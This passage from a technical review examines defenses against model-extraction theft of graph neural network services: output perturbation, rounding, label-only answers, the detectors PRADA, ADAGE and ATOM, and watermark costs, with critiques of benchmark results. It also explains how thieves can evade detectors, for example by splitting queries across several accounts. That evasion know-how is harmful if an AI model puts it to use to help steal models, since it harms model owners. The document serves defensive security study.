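Each class pulls the weights in its own direction, and the scores determine how much each pull counts. The owner picks an unhelpful direction z in the space of weights and calculates cᵢ, which is how far class i's pull moves the surrogate in that direction (the inner product of ∇θ log gᵢ(x) and z). The service then returns the scores ỹ that solve:

maximize Σᵢ ỹᵢ · cᵢ, subject to Σᵢ ỹᵢ = 1, ỹᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

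The last condition limits the total change to ε. Mazeika and colleagues prove that a simple procedure finds the best solution. It adds ε/2 to the score of the class with the highest c and subtracts the same amount from the class with the lowest c, moving on to the next lowest if that class's score reaches zero.

In the example, suppose c is (−2, 0, 1) and ε is 0.2. The service moves 0.1 from neural networks to theory and returns (0.35, 0.40, 0.25). The sum the owner wants to increase rises from −0.75 to −0.45, and the label changes to rule learning. The label cannot change if the top two scores differ by more than ε, because the top class loses at most ε/2 and any other class gains at most ε/2.

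| Method | Returned scores | Label that a customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | Neural networks |
| Strong noise, one possible draw | (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) | Rule learning |
| Two-bit rounding | (1/3, 1/3, 0) | Tie |
| Label only | (1, 0, 0) | Neural networks |
| Gradient redirection, ε = 0.2 | (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) | Rule learning |

The owner can't see the thief's model, so the owner trains a stand-in to use in the calculation. Mazeika and colleagues found that perturbations designed for the stand-in also harm the thief's model, especially if the owner trains the stand-in on the thief's queries and stops early. They also use the same z, a list of ones, for every query, so that the effects of the perturbations add up instead of canceling out.

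The experiments used image classifiers, and the thief's queries resembled the target's training images. The table shows the thief's accuracy when the defense lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by one percentage point. The random perturbation blends the scores with a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Dataset | No defense (%) | Random perturbation (%) | Gradient redirection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
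| CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 56.6 |
| CUB200 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 45.9 |

This is a much better tradeoff than random perturbation offers, but it requires large changes to the scores. With an average total change of 0.1, the thief's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 90.5%. The experiments also favored the defense, because the thief sent all the queries in one batch and the owner could train the stand-in on exactly those queries. A real service receives the thief's queries mixed with everyone else's.

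A thief can respond by ignoring the scores and training on the top label. This made the surrogate less accurate in most settings that Mazeika and colleagues tested, but it preserved accuracy against the more aggressive versions of the defense.

### The version in GraphIP-Bench

GraphIP-Bench lists gradient redirection as a query-detection method that, according to its appendix, alters only the answers to suspicious queries. The original method, by Mazeika and colleagues, has no detector. They assume that a thief's queries may look like anyone else's and that the owner "may not even know they are under attack", so their method alters answers at all times. It is therefore output perturbation, and the benchmark tests an adaptation of it.

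The adaptation does little against a thief who uses labels. On Cora, seven of the twelve attacks reached exactly the same fidelity against gradient redirection as against label-only output. This is probably because these attacks learn only from the top label, which neither defense changed.

Zhao and colleagues report that gradient redirection lowers accuracy on Photo by about 23 points, which they attribute to the defense flagging honest queries. Unstable training of the target is a more likely cause, since accuracy under gradient redirection varied between seeds by a standard deviation of 17.6 points. The defense also preserved every marker label on Photo, as did label-only output, which was 95.5% accurate. They also report a loss of about 45 points on Computers, but their table shows the protected model at 52.4%, above the undefended average of 44.6%.

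### What each side loses on node classification

The table shows results for Cora at budget 0.25, where an undefended model is 79.4% accurate. MEA0 learns from labels. The data-free variant shown here learns from scores, and CEGA appears to do so too.

| Defense | Accuracy for customers (%) | MEA0 fidelity (%) | CEGA fidelity (%) | Data-free fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 79.4 | 92.3 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
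| Strong noise | 79.2 | 89.7 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| Two-bit rounding | 73.3 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 79.5 |
| Label only | 79.6 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Gradient redirection | 79.8 | 92.9 | 89.4 | 87.1 |

Rounding has the largest effect, but it lowers customers' accuracy by about six points. It hurts attacks that learn from scores more than it hurts MEA0. On CiteSeer, CEGA reaches only 65.4% with rounded answers, compared with 90.9% when the model returns only labels. A thief who notices this can switch to MEA0, which reaches 83.2% on the same rounded answers, so an owner should judge a defense by the attack that does best against it.

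Label-only output makes a good baseline for measuring the cost of rounding, because it leaves every label unchanged. The next table compares the two.

| Graph | Accuracy lost by customers (points) | MEA0 fidelity lost by the thief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| CiteSeer | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| PubMed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CoauthorCS | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| RomanEmpire | 7.5 | 3.4 |
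| AmazonRatings | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Rounding hurt the thief more than the customers only on AmazonRatings. On the other datasets, it either changed little or hurt customers at least as much. The two columns are not exactly comparable because accuracy and fidelity measure different things, but an owner would struggle to justify the losses on CiteSeer.

### Fidelity to a degraded service

Strong noise may cost the thief almost nothing on AmazonRatings, although MEA0's fidelity is 78.3% with strong noise and 94.0% with label-only output. Customers' accuracy hardly changes. Fidelity here is the surrogate's agreement with the noisy service. Judging by the marker inputs, the noise changes about one label in five, so even a perfect copy of the original model would match the noisy answers only about 80% of the time, which is close to the surrogate's 78.3%.

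Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. In their tests of different architectures, MEA0 reached 87.5% fidelity on AmazonRatings without a defense and 87.9% with strong noise. A surrogate could hardly match randomly changing answers that often, so these runs probably compared it with the unperturbed model, and by that measure the noise gave no protection.

Rounding works differently because it always changes the same answer in the same way, so a surrogate can learn the changes. On AmazonRatings, the rounded service kept about 71% of the original labels, and MEA0 matched the rounded service on 90% of nodes. The surrogate can therefore agree with the original model on at most about 81% of nodes. Rounding leaves the thief with a copy of a worse model, but paying customers also get that model's answers.

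Fidelity to a degraded service can also be misleadingly high. Surrogates from Realistic, the attack that reconstructs missing edges, matched the rounded service on 100% of nodes in every run on three graphs. On AmazonRatings, one of the three, the same attack reached only 65.2% with label-only output. The 100% scores are much more likely to come from a fault in how the attack and the rounding interact than from perfect copying.

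Mazeika and colleagues avoid these problems by scoring the surrogate against the true labels, which shows directly how useful the stolen model is.

### Where rounding stops an attack

Rounding had its largest effect on ENZYMES, where the model assigns whole graphs to six classes. MEA0's fidelity fell from 92.2% to 16.7%, or one in six, and two other attacks fell to about the same level. The surrogates had probably learned to give the same answer for every graph.

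However, the target was only 24.8% accurate, when guessing would give 16.7%, so there was little to protect. A model this uncertain tends to give all six classes similar scores, which rounding can easily make equal. Honest customers would receive the same uninformative answers. CEGA and one data-free attack still reached about 60% fidelity, so the rounded scores remained useful to a thief. On PROTEINS, where the target was 67.5% accurate, rounding reduced MEA0's fidelity from 95.5% to 83.8% and CEGA's only from 97.1% to 94.7%.

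In link prediction on Cora, rounding reduced five of eleven attacks to exactly 28.9%. Zhao and colleagues identify this as the share of positive edges in the test data, so a surrogate that always predicts an edge would get this score. The CEGA attack still reached 87.8%, compared with 92.1% without a defense.

Gradient redirection had more effect here than on node classification. It reduced MEA0's fidelity from 95.3% to 70.9%, and three other strong attacks ended between 71% and 72%. A surrogate that always predicts "no edge" would score 71.1%, so these copies may be worthless despite their respectable fidelity. (According to the paper's discussion, gradient redirection stays within five points of the undefended result in every case, but the paper's own table contradicts this.) The defense still failed overall because MEA2, another of Wu's attacks, kept a fidelity of 94.3%.

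### When hiding the scores helps the thief

On RomanEmpire, withholding the scores made theft easier. In the tests of different architectures, MEA0's fidelity rose from 63.1% with full scores to 71.6% with labels alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a GCN's scores are noisy on heterophilic graphs, so removing them gives the surrogate a cleaner signal.

Heterophily can't be the whole explanation, because fidelity also rose on CiteSeer, where 74% of edges join nodes of the same class. It went from 79.7% to 87.6% for a GCN target and from 76.7% to 83.0% for a GAT. A simpler possibility is that a surrogate trained on scores must reproduce the whole vector, while one trained on labels only has to predict the top class, which is all that fidelity measures. However, fidelity hardly changed on Cora, and for a GCN target on OGBN-Arxiv it fell from 83.6% to 78.7%.

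This may also explain why MEA0 did much better on RomanEmpire in the main experiment, where it reached 77.0% without a defense. Limiting the output to labels barely changed that result (77.7%), so the attack seems to have learned from labels in the main experiment and from scores in the architecture tests. If so, the supposed ceiling near 64% on this graph comes partly from how the attack used the answers, and a thief can avoid that part of the limit by discarding the scores.

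### Services that return embeddings

Some services return an embedding of each node instead of class scores. Customers can use embeddings to search, group similar items, or train their own classifiers. An embedding has no top label, so the owner cannot return only the label and withhold the scores.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* shows how much such a service can give away. A graph foundation model learns from many graphs and can handle new ones without further training. The study attacks GraphCLIP, which combines a graph encoder with a text encoder. The graph encoder turns a node and its surroundings into an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for descriptions such as "a paper about deep learning". To classify a node, the model picks the description whose embedding is most similar:

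label(v) = argmaxₖ cos(f(v), tₖ)

Here f(v) is the node's embedding and tₖ is the embedding of description k. GraphCLIP's developers trained only the graph encoder and left the text encoder, a publicly available model, unchanged. The thief can download the same text encoder and needs to copy only the other half. The thief queries the service with public graphs and trains a surrogate encoder g to reproduce the embeddings:

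(1/N) · Σᵥ ‖g(v) − f(v)‖²

Training the target model required private pairs of graphs and written summaries, which are expensive to produce, but the thief needs none of them. The attack took about 0.07% of the original training time, and the surrogate's average accuracy over seven datasets was only 0.15 percentage points lower than the target's.

A surrogate that closely copies the embeddings can also perform tasks that the thief never queried. If all embeddings have length 1, an error of size δ in a node's embedding changes its similarity to any description by at most δ. Suppose a node's similarity is 0.80 to the best-matching description and 0.60 to the next. The surrogate will choose the same description as long as its error is below 0.10, because each similarity then changes by less than half the gap between them. This bound holds for any description, including ones the thief thinks of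 later.

The same bound makes noise and rounding difficult to use. If a perturbation is small enough to preserve the customers' classifications, a surrogate that exactly reproduces the perturbed embeddings will preserve those classifications too. Random noise protects even less, because training the surrogate to minimize squared error over many examples averages the noise out. Gradient redirection, as Mazeika and colleagues define it, doesn't apply directly to embeddings, because it redistributes probabilities that sum to 1.

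An owner could keep the embeddings on the server, let customers submit their own descriptions, and return only the best match. A thief would then learn one label per query instead of hundreds of numbers that work for any task. Customers could still sort nodes into classes the model was never trained on (zero-shot classification), but they could no longer use the embeddings for search, grouping or training their own classifiers.

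## Detecting theft from the pattern of queries

Noise and rounding change the answers that every customer gets. A service that detects theft from the pattern of queries can leave honest customers alone and change only the answers it gives to suspected thieves. The process has four steps:

1. The service records each account's queries.
2. It computes a statistic from them, such as how far apart the queries are or how much of the graph they cover.
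3. It compares the statistic with what it would expect from an honest customer.
4. If the difference is too large, it blocks the account, returns wrong answers or adds noise.

The third step is the hardest, because the owner has to know what honest use looks like. Of the four detectors below, PRADA and adaptive misinformation come from research on image classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues adapted both to graphs for GraphIP-Bench. ATOM and ADAGE were designed for graphs.

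### Two detectors from image recognition

Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA in 2019. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label. The distances between an honest customer's images should roughly follow a bell curve. Many thieves at the time made new queries by altering earlier images in small, regular steps, which makes many of the distances almost equal. PRADA checks for this with a standard test of how closely numbers follow a bell curve:

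W = (Σᵢ aᵢ · d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

The dᵢ are the distances, the d₍ᵢ₎ are those distances in increasing order, d̄ is their average, and the aᵢ are fixed weights from a statistical table. W is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve. For example, a user with distances 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 gets a W of 0.99, while a user with distances 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 gets 0.55. With a cutoff of 0.9, PRADA would flag only the second user, although in practice it needs far more than five distances.

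A thief who queries real nodes of a graph does not take such regular steps. These nodes come from the same graph as the ones honest customers query, so the distances may look alike. The distances between honest customers' queries may not follow a bell curve either, for instance when every feature is either zero or one.

Adaptive misinformation, which Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi published in 2020, judges each query on its own. Thieves often lack data like the target's training data and send unrelated images instead, and the target is usually less confident about those. The service therefore returns a mixture:

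ỹ = (1 − α) · y + α · m, with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν · (y_max − t)))

Here y is the true list of scores, y_max is the highest score in it, and m is the output of a second model that the owner trained to be wrong. The constant ν is large, so α works almost like a switch. If y_max is above the threshold t, the customer gets the true answer, and otherwise the wrong one.

Suppose t is 0.7. The paper with the scores (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) in the earlier example gets its true label, and the paper with (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) gets a wrong one. But the second paper is an ordinary input near a class boundary. If a model often has low confidence on ordinary nodes, this defense will often give honest customers wrong labels.

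### How ADAGE counts communities

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) is based on the assumption that a thief who wants the whole model has to query all parts of the graph, while an honest customer usually needs only one part, such as a group of similar users for an advertising campaign.

The owner first uses a standard algorithm, Louvain, to divide the training graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest. For each community, the owner stores the average of its nodes' embeddings. When a query arrives, the service finds the community whose average is closest to the query's embedding and adds that community to the account's list. The coverage τ is the fraction of all communities that are on the list.

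If the service returns class scores, it sometimes swaps the score of the top class with that of a randomly chosen class. The probability of a swap is:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(η · (1 − 2τ)))

With η = 10, the value used in the experiments, ρ stays close to 0 at low coverage, reaches 0.5 when the account has covered half of the communities, and then rises quickly toward 1.

Suppose a citation network has ten communities and two customers send 100 queries each. The first is a medical research group that asks only about papers in two communities. The second is a thief who sends ten queries about each community in turn.

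| Communities covered so far | Coverage τ | Probability of a swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 88 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | Above 99.9 |

The research group never gets past the second row and will probably receive no altered answers. The thief should expect about 55 swapped answers, but only one or two among the first 40. A thief who stops after four communities therefore gets 40 answers that are nearly all unaltered.

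For services that return embeddings, ADAGE adds random noise that grows with coverage. With the settings used for ACM, a network of 3,025 research papers in three classes, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.001 at 20% coverage, 1 at 40% and 1,000 at 60%. This schedule comes from a 2023 defense for image encoders.

### How well ADAGE worked in its own tests

Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE on six graphs with four architectures. They trained each target on 20% of the nodes and gave the thief a separate 30%, of which the thief queried up to a quarter, or 226 nodes on ACM. The table shows the results for a GAT that returns class scores. The last column is an average over three honest customers, each of whom queried the nodes of a single community in the test data.

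| Graph | Target accuracy (%) | Copy without a defense (%) | Copy with ADAGE (%) | Honest customers with ADAGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 90.0 | 88.5 | 36.9 | 87.9 |
| DBLP | 76.3 | 74.1 | 28.4 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 83.1 | 83.8 | 39.6 | 80.4 |
| CiteSeer | 81.9 | 80.5 | 30.6 | 81.0 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.4 | 91.1 | 40.6 | 88.4 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 94.2 | 92.8 | 55.2 | 91.9 |

These results are far better than those of noise or rounding in GraphIP-Bench. Honest customers lose one to three points of accuracy, while the copies lose between 38 and 52. On ACM, a small amount of constant noise left the copy at 87.5% accuracy, and enough noise to ruin the copy also cut the honest customer's accuracy to 37.0%. ADAGE adds only 1% to 3.4% to the running time.

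The defense damages the copies more than the formula predicts, though. On ACM, the owner uses 300 communities, so 226 queries can cover at most 75% of them. Even if every query lands in a new community, the probability of a swap averages only about 34% over the whole run. At least two thirds of the thief's labels should then be intact, and a copy trained on them should do much better than 36.9% accuracy, which is close to guessing among three classes. This may be because the experiments applied the final coverage to all of the thief's answers at once. A live service cannot do that, because it has to answer the first queries before it can measure the customer's final coverage.

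The link prediction results have a different problem. A link predictor gives only two answers, so a thief can improve a copy that is wrong more than half the time by reversing every answer. On Cora, with an architecture called GIN, ADAGE reduced a copy's accuracy from 76.1% to 32.9%, but reversing the answers would raise it to 67.1%. With four other combinations of graph and architecture, accuracy ended between 45% and 49%, so reversing the answers would gain little.

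Xu and colleagues also tested the defense against thieves who knew about it. Some sent the same query many times and averaged the answers, which barely helped with up to 200 repeats. When the service returned embeddings, a copy made with 2,000 repeats per node was still about 14% less accurate than one made without a defense. A thief who knew the communities and kept queries within a few of them did better. On ACM, this thief's copy reached 55.2%, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary thief and 87.3% without a defense.

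### Learning what theft looks like

*ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on examples of theft instead of using a statistic chosen in advance. The detector processes an account's queries in order and predicts after each one whether the account belongs to a thief.

ATOM first turns each query into a list of numbers by averaging the embeddings of the queried node and its neighbors. It then scales the list by the node's position in the graph, which it measures with the k-core number. A node's k-core number is the largest k for which the node belongs to a group whose members each have at least k neighbors within the group. In the five-paper example at the start, P, Q and R all cite one another, so each has two neighbors in the group and a k-core number of 2. S and T have a k-core number of 1. The scaling factor is:

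1 + λ · (2 · sigmoid(λ · log k / log k_max) − 1)

Here k_max is the highest k-core number in the graph, and sigmoid(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With λ = 1, the factor is 1 for S and T and about 1.46 for P, Q and R. Queries about well-connected nodes therefore stand out more. Cheng and colleagues argue that these nodes are the most useful to a thief.

The detector also computes how much each query differs from the one before. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier queries, takes in both the query and the change. Reinforcement learning trains the decision rule by rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing wrong ones. The penalty for missing a thief is larger than the penalty for accusing an honest customer, and the largest penalty is for giving nearly everyone the same verdict.

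Training the detector requires examples of thieves, which Cheng and colleagues simulated with three algorithms from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labeling. The algorithms prioritize nodes that are central, that influence many others, or that the model is unsure about. Cheng and colleagues kept only the query sequences that produced a good copy of the model and mixed them with sequences from simulated honest users.

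ATOM was tested on three citation networks and two small networks of web pages, with a GCN as the target. Detectors were compared by F1 score, which both missed thieves and false alarms lower. PRADA scored between 11% and 19% and caught fewer than one thief in five on every graph. TimesNet, the best general-purpose sequence model on Cora, scored 82.2% there but only 59.2% on CiteSeer. In the step-by-step test, ATOM did better than the other detectors after 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the queries. The differences were small at 25%, because an account's first queries reveal little.

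The simulated thieves in the tests used the same three algorithms as those in training, so the results don't show whether ATOM would catch a thief who picks nodes at random, as simple attacks do, or who uses a newer method such as CEGA.

### What happened in GraphIP-Bench

Zhao and colleagues tested PRADA and adaptive misinformation on all ten graphs, but did not test ATOM or ADAGE. The table shows the service's accuracy and, in parentheses, the share of marker inputs whose label the defense did not change.

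| Graph | Accuracy without a defense (%) | With PRADA (%) | With adaptive misinformation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.4 | 40.2 (43) | 41.0 (49) |
| CiteSeer | 67.8 | 69.3 (100) | 39.8 (53) |
| PubMed | 78.0 | 78.0 (100) | 44.1 (49) |
| Computers | 44.6 | 46.0 (100) | 28.0 (64) |
| Photo | 90.1 | 87.0 (100) | 46.3 (50) |
| CoauthorCS | 87.4 | 75.0 (80) | 52.4 (59) |
| CoauthorPhysics | 89.3 | 83.4 (89) | 59.0 (63) |
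| OGBN-Arxiv | 37.7 | 37.0 (100) | 19.9 (52) |
| RomanEmpire | 42.8 | 19.7 (25) | 22.5 (51) |
| AmazonRatings | 41.7 | 41.8 (100) | 33.9 (49) |

Adaptive misinformation causes a loss of 30 to 44 points on five of the ten graphs and at least 16 on four others. The share of unchanged markers is between 49% and 64% on all ten, although the graphs differ greatly in size, number of classes and difficulty. A detector that responded to real differences between queries would be unlikely to flag such similar shares on every graph. At the default threshold, it probably flags a large, nearly fixed part of ordinary traffic as suspicious.

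PRADA changed none of the markers on six graphs, where accuracy stayed within about three points of the undefended model, but it did serious damage on Cora and RomanEmpire. Graph size doesn't explain the difference, although Zhao and colleagues write that PRADA preserves accuracy on smaller graphs. Cora is the smallest of the ten, and PRADA does no harm on OGBN-Arxiv, the largest. Homophily doesn't explain it either, since Cora is strongly homophilic and RomanEmpire is not, and PRADA leaves both homophilic PubMed and heterophilic AmazonRatings intact.

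A more likely cause is the cutoff, which is the same for every graph. On some graphs, it misclassifies ordinary queries as theft. An owner would have to set the cutoff using traffic from the actual service, and a setting that works for one graph may not work for another.

On CiteSeer, PRADA worked as intended against MEA0, the simplest attack. It flagged the attacker's queries but not the test queries. The attack's fidelity fell to 33.5%, compared with about 92% when the service returns only labels, and accuracy remained at 69.3%.

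On Cora, MEA0's fidelity fell to 42%, but this figure again measures agreement with the defended service. That service kept only 43% of the marker labels, so even a perfect copy of the original model would score only about 43%. The thief's copy may therefore be nearly as good as before, while honest customers have lost half of their accuracy.

### Who counts as an honest customer?

The public graphs in these studies have no records of real customers, so the researchers had to simulate honest use, and their methods differed widely. GraphIP-Bench represents an honest customer's queries with test nodes from across the graph. A thief's queries look much the same, so the benchmark may exaggerate the harm to customers who need only a small part of the graph. In the ADAGE experiments, honest customers query only a few communities, which is the behavior that ADAGE rewards.

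ATOM's theoretical analysis assumes that honest users try to cover as much of the graph as they can with few queries, while thieves concentrate on valuable nodes and keep their coverage low to avoid attention. ADAGE assumes nearly the opposite, so the same broad set of queries would count as honest in ATOM's analysis and as theft under ADAGE.

Either assumption can be right, depending on the service. A shop that asks about its own customers may query only a small part of a social network. A bank that screens all of its accounts for fraud every night will query the whole graph, and ADAGE would soon alter almost every answer.

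Xu and colleagues consider such customers rare and expect them to receive much smaller penalties than thieves. Their formula doesn't guarantee this, because it gives any two accounts with the same coverage the same penalty. Their tests of broader use stop at five communities of the test data, where a GAT on ACM was 86.8% accurate, compared with 88.7% for one community. Coverage also never goes down, so a customer who explores a new area every month will eventually reach the steep part of the curve.

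A suggested refinement gives a community less weight if the customer has queried only a few of its nodes. A community with q queries and n nodes would count as 1 − exp(−γ · q / n) instead of 1. With γ set to 1, a community of 50 nodes that received one stray query would count as about 0.02. This protects curious customers, but also a thief who sends one query to each community.

False alarms are a problem even if the detector's assumptions about honest use are right. Suppose a detector catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 10% of honest customers. In a test with equal numbers of both, its F1 score is 90%. In a service with 1,000 customers, of whom ten are thieves, it flags nine thieves and 99 honest customers, and its F1 score drops to about 15%. Blocking every flagged account would be a poor response. ADAGE's gradual penalty is gentler, but a bank that unknowingly receives wrong fraud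 labels may be worse off than one that is locked out and can complain.

An owner with real traffic can test the detector before turning it on by running it on old query logs and checking which customers it would have flagged.

### Several accounts, one thief

All four detectors check one account or one query at a time. In the example with ten communities, a thief could open five accounts and query two communities from each. No account would have more than a 0.25% chance of a swap, and the thief would get clean answers from the whole graph.

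Splitting queries between accounts also works with the settings for ACM. A thief who divides 226 queries between two accounts can cover at most 38% of the 300 communities with each, so the average probability of a swap is at most about 1%. With five accounts, the probability stays below 0.1% even for the last query.

For services that return embeddings, Xu and colleagues propose transforming the embeddings differently for each account, for example by reordering the numbers. This lowers accuracy for honest customers by less than five points. A thief with two accounts has to send many of the same queries from both and train a model to convert one version into the other.

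| Accounts | Accuracy of the copy on ACM (%) | Computing time for the conversion (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.8 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 59.5 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 66.8 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 70.7 | 6.15 |

Xu and colleagues point out that the thief with 20 accounts spends about 1,107 times as much computing time as training the model from scratch would take. The thief's total is about six hours, which implies that this small model trains in only about 20 seconds. Six hours of computing costs little, and a thief who lacks the owner's training labels cannot train the model from scratch anyway. The comparison would look different for a large model, where both training and conversion could take much longer.

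The transformation doesn't help if the service returns labels, since a label such as "neural networks" means the same thing in every account. Xu and colleagues suggest then using identity checks to make accounts harder to open, or making revealing queries harder to send, for example by requiring the customer's computer to solve a puzzle first.

The owner could also look for accounts that work together. Adding up the coverage of all accounts would not reveal them, because honest customers together will cover the whole graph. The owner would need another link between accounts, such as a shared payment method or queries that complement each other suspiciously well without overlapping. Zhao and colleagues did not test detection across accounts and list it as an open problem.

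### When a few queries are enough

A detector can recognize a pattern only after some queries have arrived, and a thief may be finished by then. Podhajski and colleagues designed an attack for services with strict query limits. The thief first builds the model's embedding component without querying the target, then uses the few available queries on the most informative nodes. The attack worked on real-world graphs even with a defense against extraction in place.

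Ordinary attacks can also succeed with few queries. At the smallest budget in GraphIP-Bench, about 135 queries on Cora, the best data-free attack produced a copy with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for the target. If the owner had divided Cora into 300 communities and used ADAGE, those queries could have covered at most 45% of them. By the formula, ADAGE would have swapped about five of the 135 answers.

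A thief with only 60 queries could cover no more than 20% of the communities, roughly what an honest customer covers in the ACM experiments. To stop this thief, the owner would have to start penalizing accounts at a level of use that Xu and colleagues consider normal.

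## Comparing the costs and choosing a defense

A defense can lower a model's accuracy, add computing time, or both, and the loss of accuracy usually matters more. Ten extra minutes of training is a small delay, but if a watermark lowers accuracy by three percentage points, a service that answers a million queries a day will get 30,000 more of them wrong.

### Measuring accuracy loss fairly

An owner has to compare the defended model with an undefended one of the same architecture. Zhao and colleagues trained undefended models in three versions. The table shows each version's accuracy on six graphs, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

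| Graph | GCN, 16 hidden units (%) | GCN, 128 hidden units (%) | GraphSAGE, 128 hidden units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.4 ± 0.5 | 80.7 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 |
| PubMed | 78.0 ± 0.6 | 79.5 ± 0.2 | 77.1 ± 0.3 |
| Photo | 90.1 ± 4.8 | 95.3 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.5 |
| Computers | 44.6 ± 22.4 | 75.2 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 18.4 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 37.7 ± 3.2 | 52.3 ± 0.1 | 54.9 ± 0.0 |
| RomanEmpire | 42.8 ± 0.2 | 46.0 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 0.5 |

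The gap between architectures reaches 34.7 points on RomanEmpire, far more than the loss from most defenses. In the benchmark, the random-graph watermark uses GraphSAGE and the imperceptible trigger uses the larger GCN, so comparing either with the small GCN would usually understate its loss. On PubMed, though, this comparison would overstate the random-graph watermark's loss by 0.9 points. An owner should therefore choose an architecture before comparing defenses.

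Random variation between training runs can also hide a loss or create a false one. If an owner trains each model n times and accuracy has a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of:

s · √(2/n)

An owner should treat a loss as real only if it is at least twice the standard error, and the threshold should be higher if there are only a few runs. For the small GCN on Computers, three runs of each model give a standard error of about 18 points, so even a 30-point loss could be due to chance. Detecting a two-point loss would take roughly 1,000 runs of each model, whereas three are enough with the larger GCN.

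Label-only output shows how large this variation is. It never changes a label, so its true accuracy loss is zero, but in the benchmark its measured accuracy fell by 9.8 points on Computers and rose by 5.4 on Photo. On the other eight graphs, the difference was between 0.1 and 1.8 points, so a measured loss of one or two points may not be real.

For defenses that only change the answers, the owner can avoid the problem by scoring the same trained model's answers before and after the change. For a watermark added by fine-tuning, the owner can fine-tune a second copy for just as long without the watermark and compare the two.

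### When the owner pays for computation

The watermarks add to the computation needed for training. Zhao and colleagues timed the whole procedure, not just training, on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor, using the seven homophilic graphs from the original protocol.

| Watermark | Median time (s) | Range over the seven graphs (s) | Median peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature trigger | 2.0 | 1.9–3.9 | 0.16 |
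| SurviveWM | 2.3 | 1.5–5.6 | 0.32 |
| Random graph | 34.8 | 21.8–57.3 | 0.09 |
| Imperceptible trigger | 676 | 196–950 | 2.30 |

These times don't come from matched architectures either. The two slowest watermarks run on the larger networks, which probably explains part of the gap.

The time the imperceptible trigger takes seems to depend more on the number of features per node than on the number of nodes. It took 196 seconds on PubMed, which has 500 features per node, and 676 seconds on Cora, which has 1,433 features per node but only a seventh as many nodes. On CoauthorPhysics, with 8,415 features per node, it took 950 seconds. The owner has to repeat this step whenever the model needs retraining, so a 676-second watermark would take about 68 hours a year if the model were retrained every night.

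Testing whether a watermark survives theft is also quick on small graphs. Eleven of the benchmark's twelve attacks take about 12 minutes in total on Cora. The twelfth, Realistic, takes 90 minutes on Cora and 16 hours on CoauthorPhysics because it trains an extra model to reconstruct edges. It is rarely the strongest attack, so an owner can usually leave it out.

Defenses that act on answers add computation to every query. Noise, rounding and label-only output need only a few arithmetic operations, and all seven answer-side defenses in the benchmark use less than 0.05 GB of memory. PRADA compares each query with the account's earlier ones, so it needs more computation as the account's history grows, unless the service discards old queries.

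ADAGE compares each query with the average embedding of every community. In the timing test by Xu and colleagues, this added 0.7 to 3.1 seconds to runs of 73 to 92 seconds. If each run covered one set of 226 queries, the delay was 3 to 14 milliseconds per query. The runs probably included other work, such as training the surrogate, because a small GNN doesn't need a third of a second to answer one query. On a service that only answers queries, the percentage increase could be much larger than the reported 1% to 3.4%, though the delay would still be short.

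Xu and colleagues write that ADAGE stores a single number per user. But the service also has to record which communities an account has covered to detect when a query reaches a new one. With 300 communities, this record takes 300 bits, or about 38 bytes, per account.

ATOM needs more preparation, because the owner has to simulate thefts and train surrogates before training the detector. The service then runs one step of a recurrent network for each query, using the embeddings around the queried node. Cheng and colleagues assume the graph never changes, so the service can calculate the embeddings and k-core numbers in advance. A payment network changes constantly, so its owner would have to keep updating both.

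Some work is needed only in a dispute. Sending 20 triggers to a suspect model takes moments, but the owner also needs independent models to measure how often an unrelated model passes. Training 300 of them would take about ten minutes at two seconds each. If the real model takes six hours to train, training 300 like it would take 75 days on one processor.

### The three families side by side

The accuracy losses below for the benchmark's methods are medians over the same seven graphs. The figures for WGLE and ADAGE come from their own papers and are averages over six graphs. ADAGE's figure applies to customers who stay within one community.

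| Defense | What it protects | How the owner verifies it | Accuracy loss (points) | Computation | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature trigger | Proof of ownership for copied weights and some surrogates | Sends secret inputs to the suspect | 3.3 | 2.0 s per training | Anyone who learns the trigger can exploit it |
| Imperceptible trigger | Proof of ownership for copied weights | Sends secret inputs to the suspect | 1.7 | 676 s per training | Surrogates rarely inherit it |
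| WGLE in the training graph | Proof of ownership for copied weights and surrogates trained on scores | Reads a bit string from the suspect's scores | 2.1 | Extra fine-tuning | The suspect returns only labels |
| GrOVe fingerprint | Proof of ownership for surrogates | Compares embeddings with those of reference models | 0 | Reference models for a dispute | Misses 26% of surrogates |
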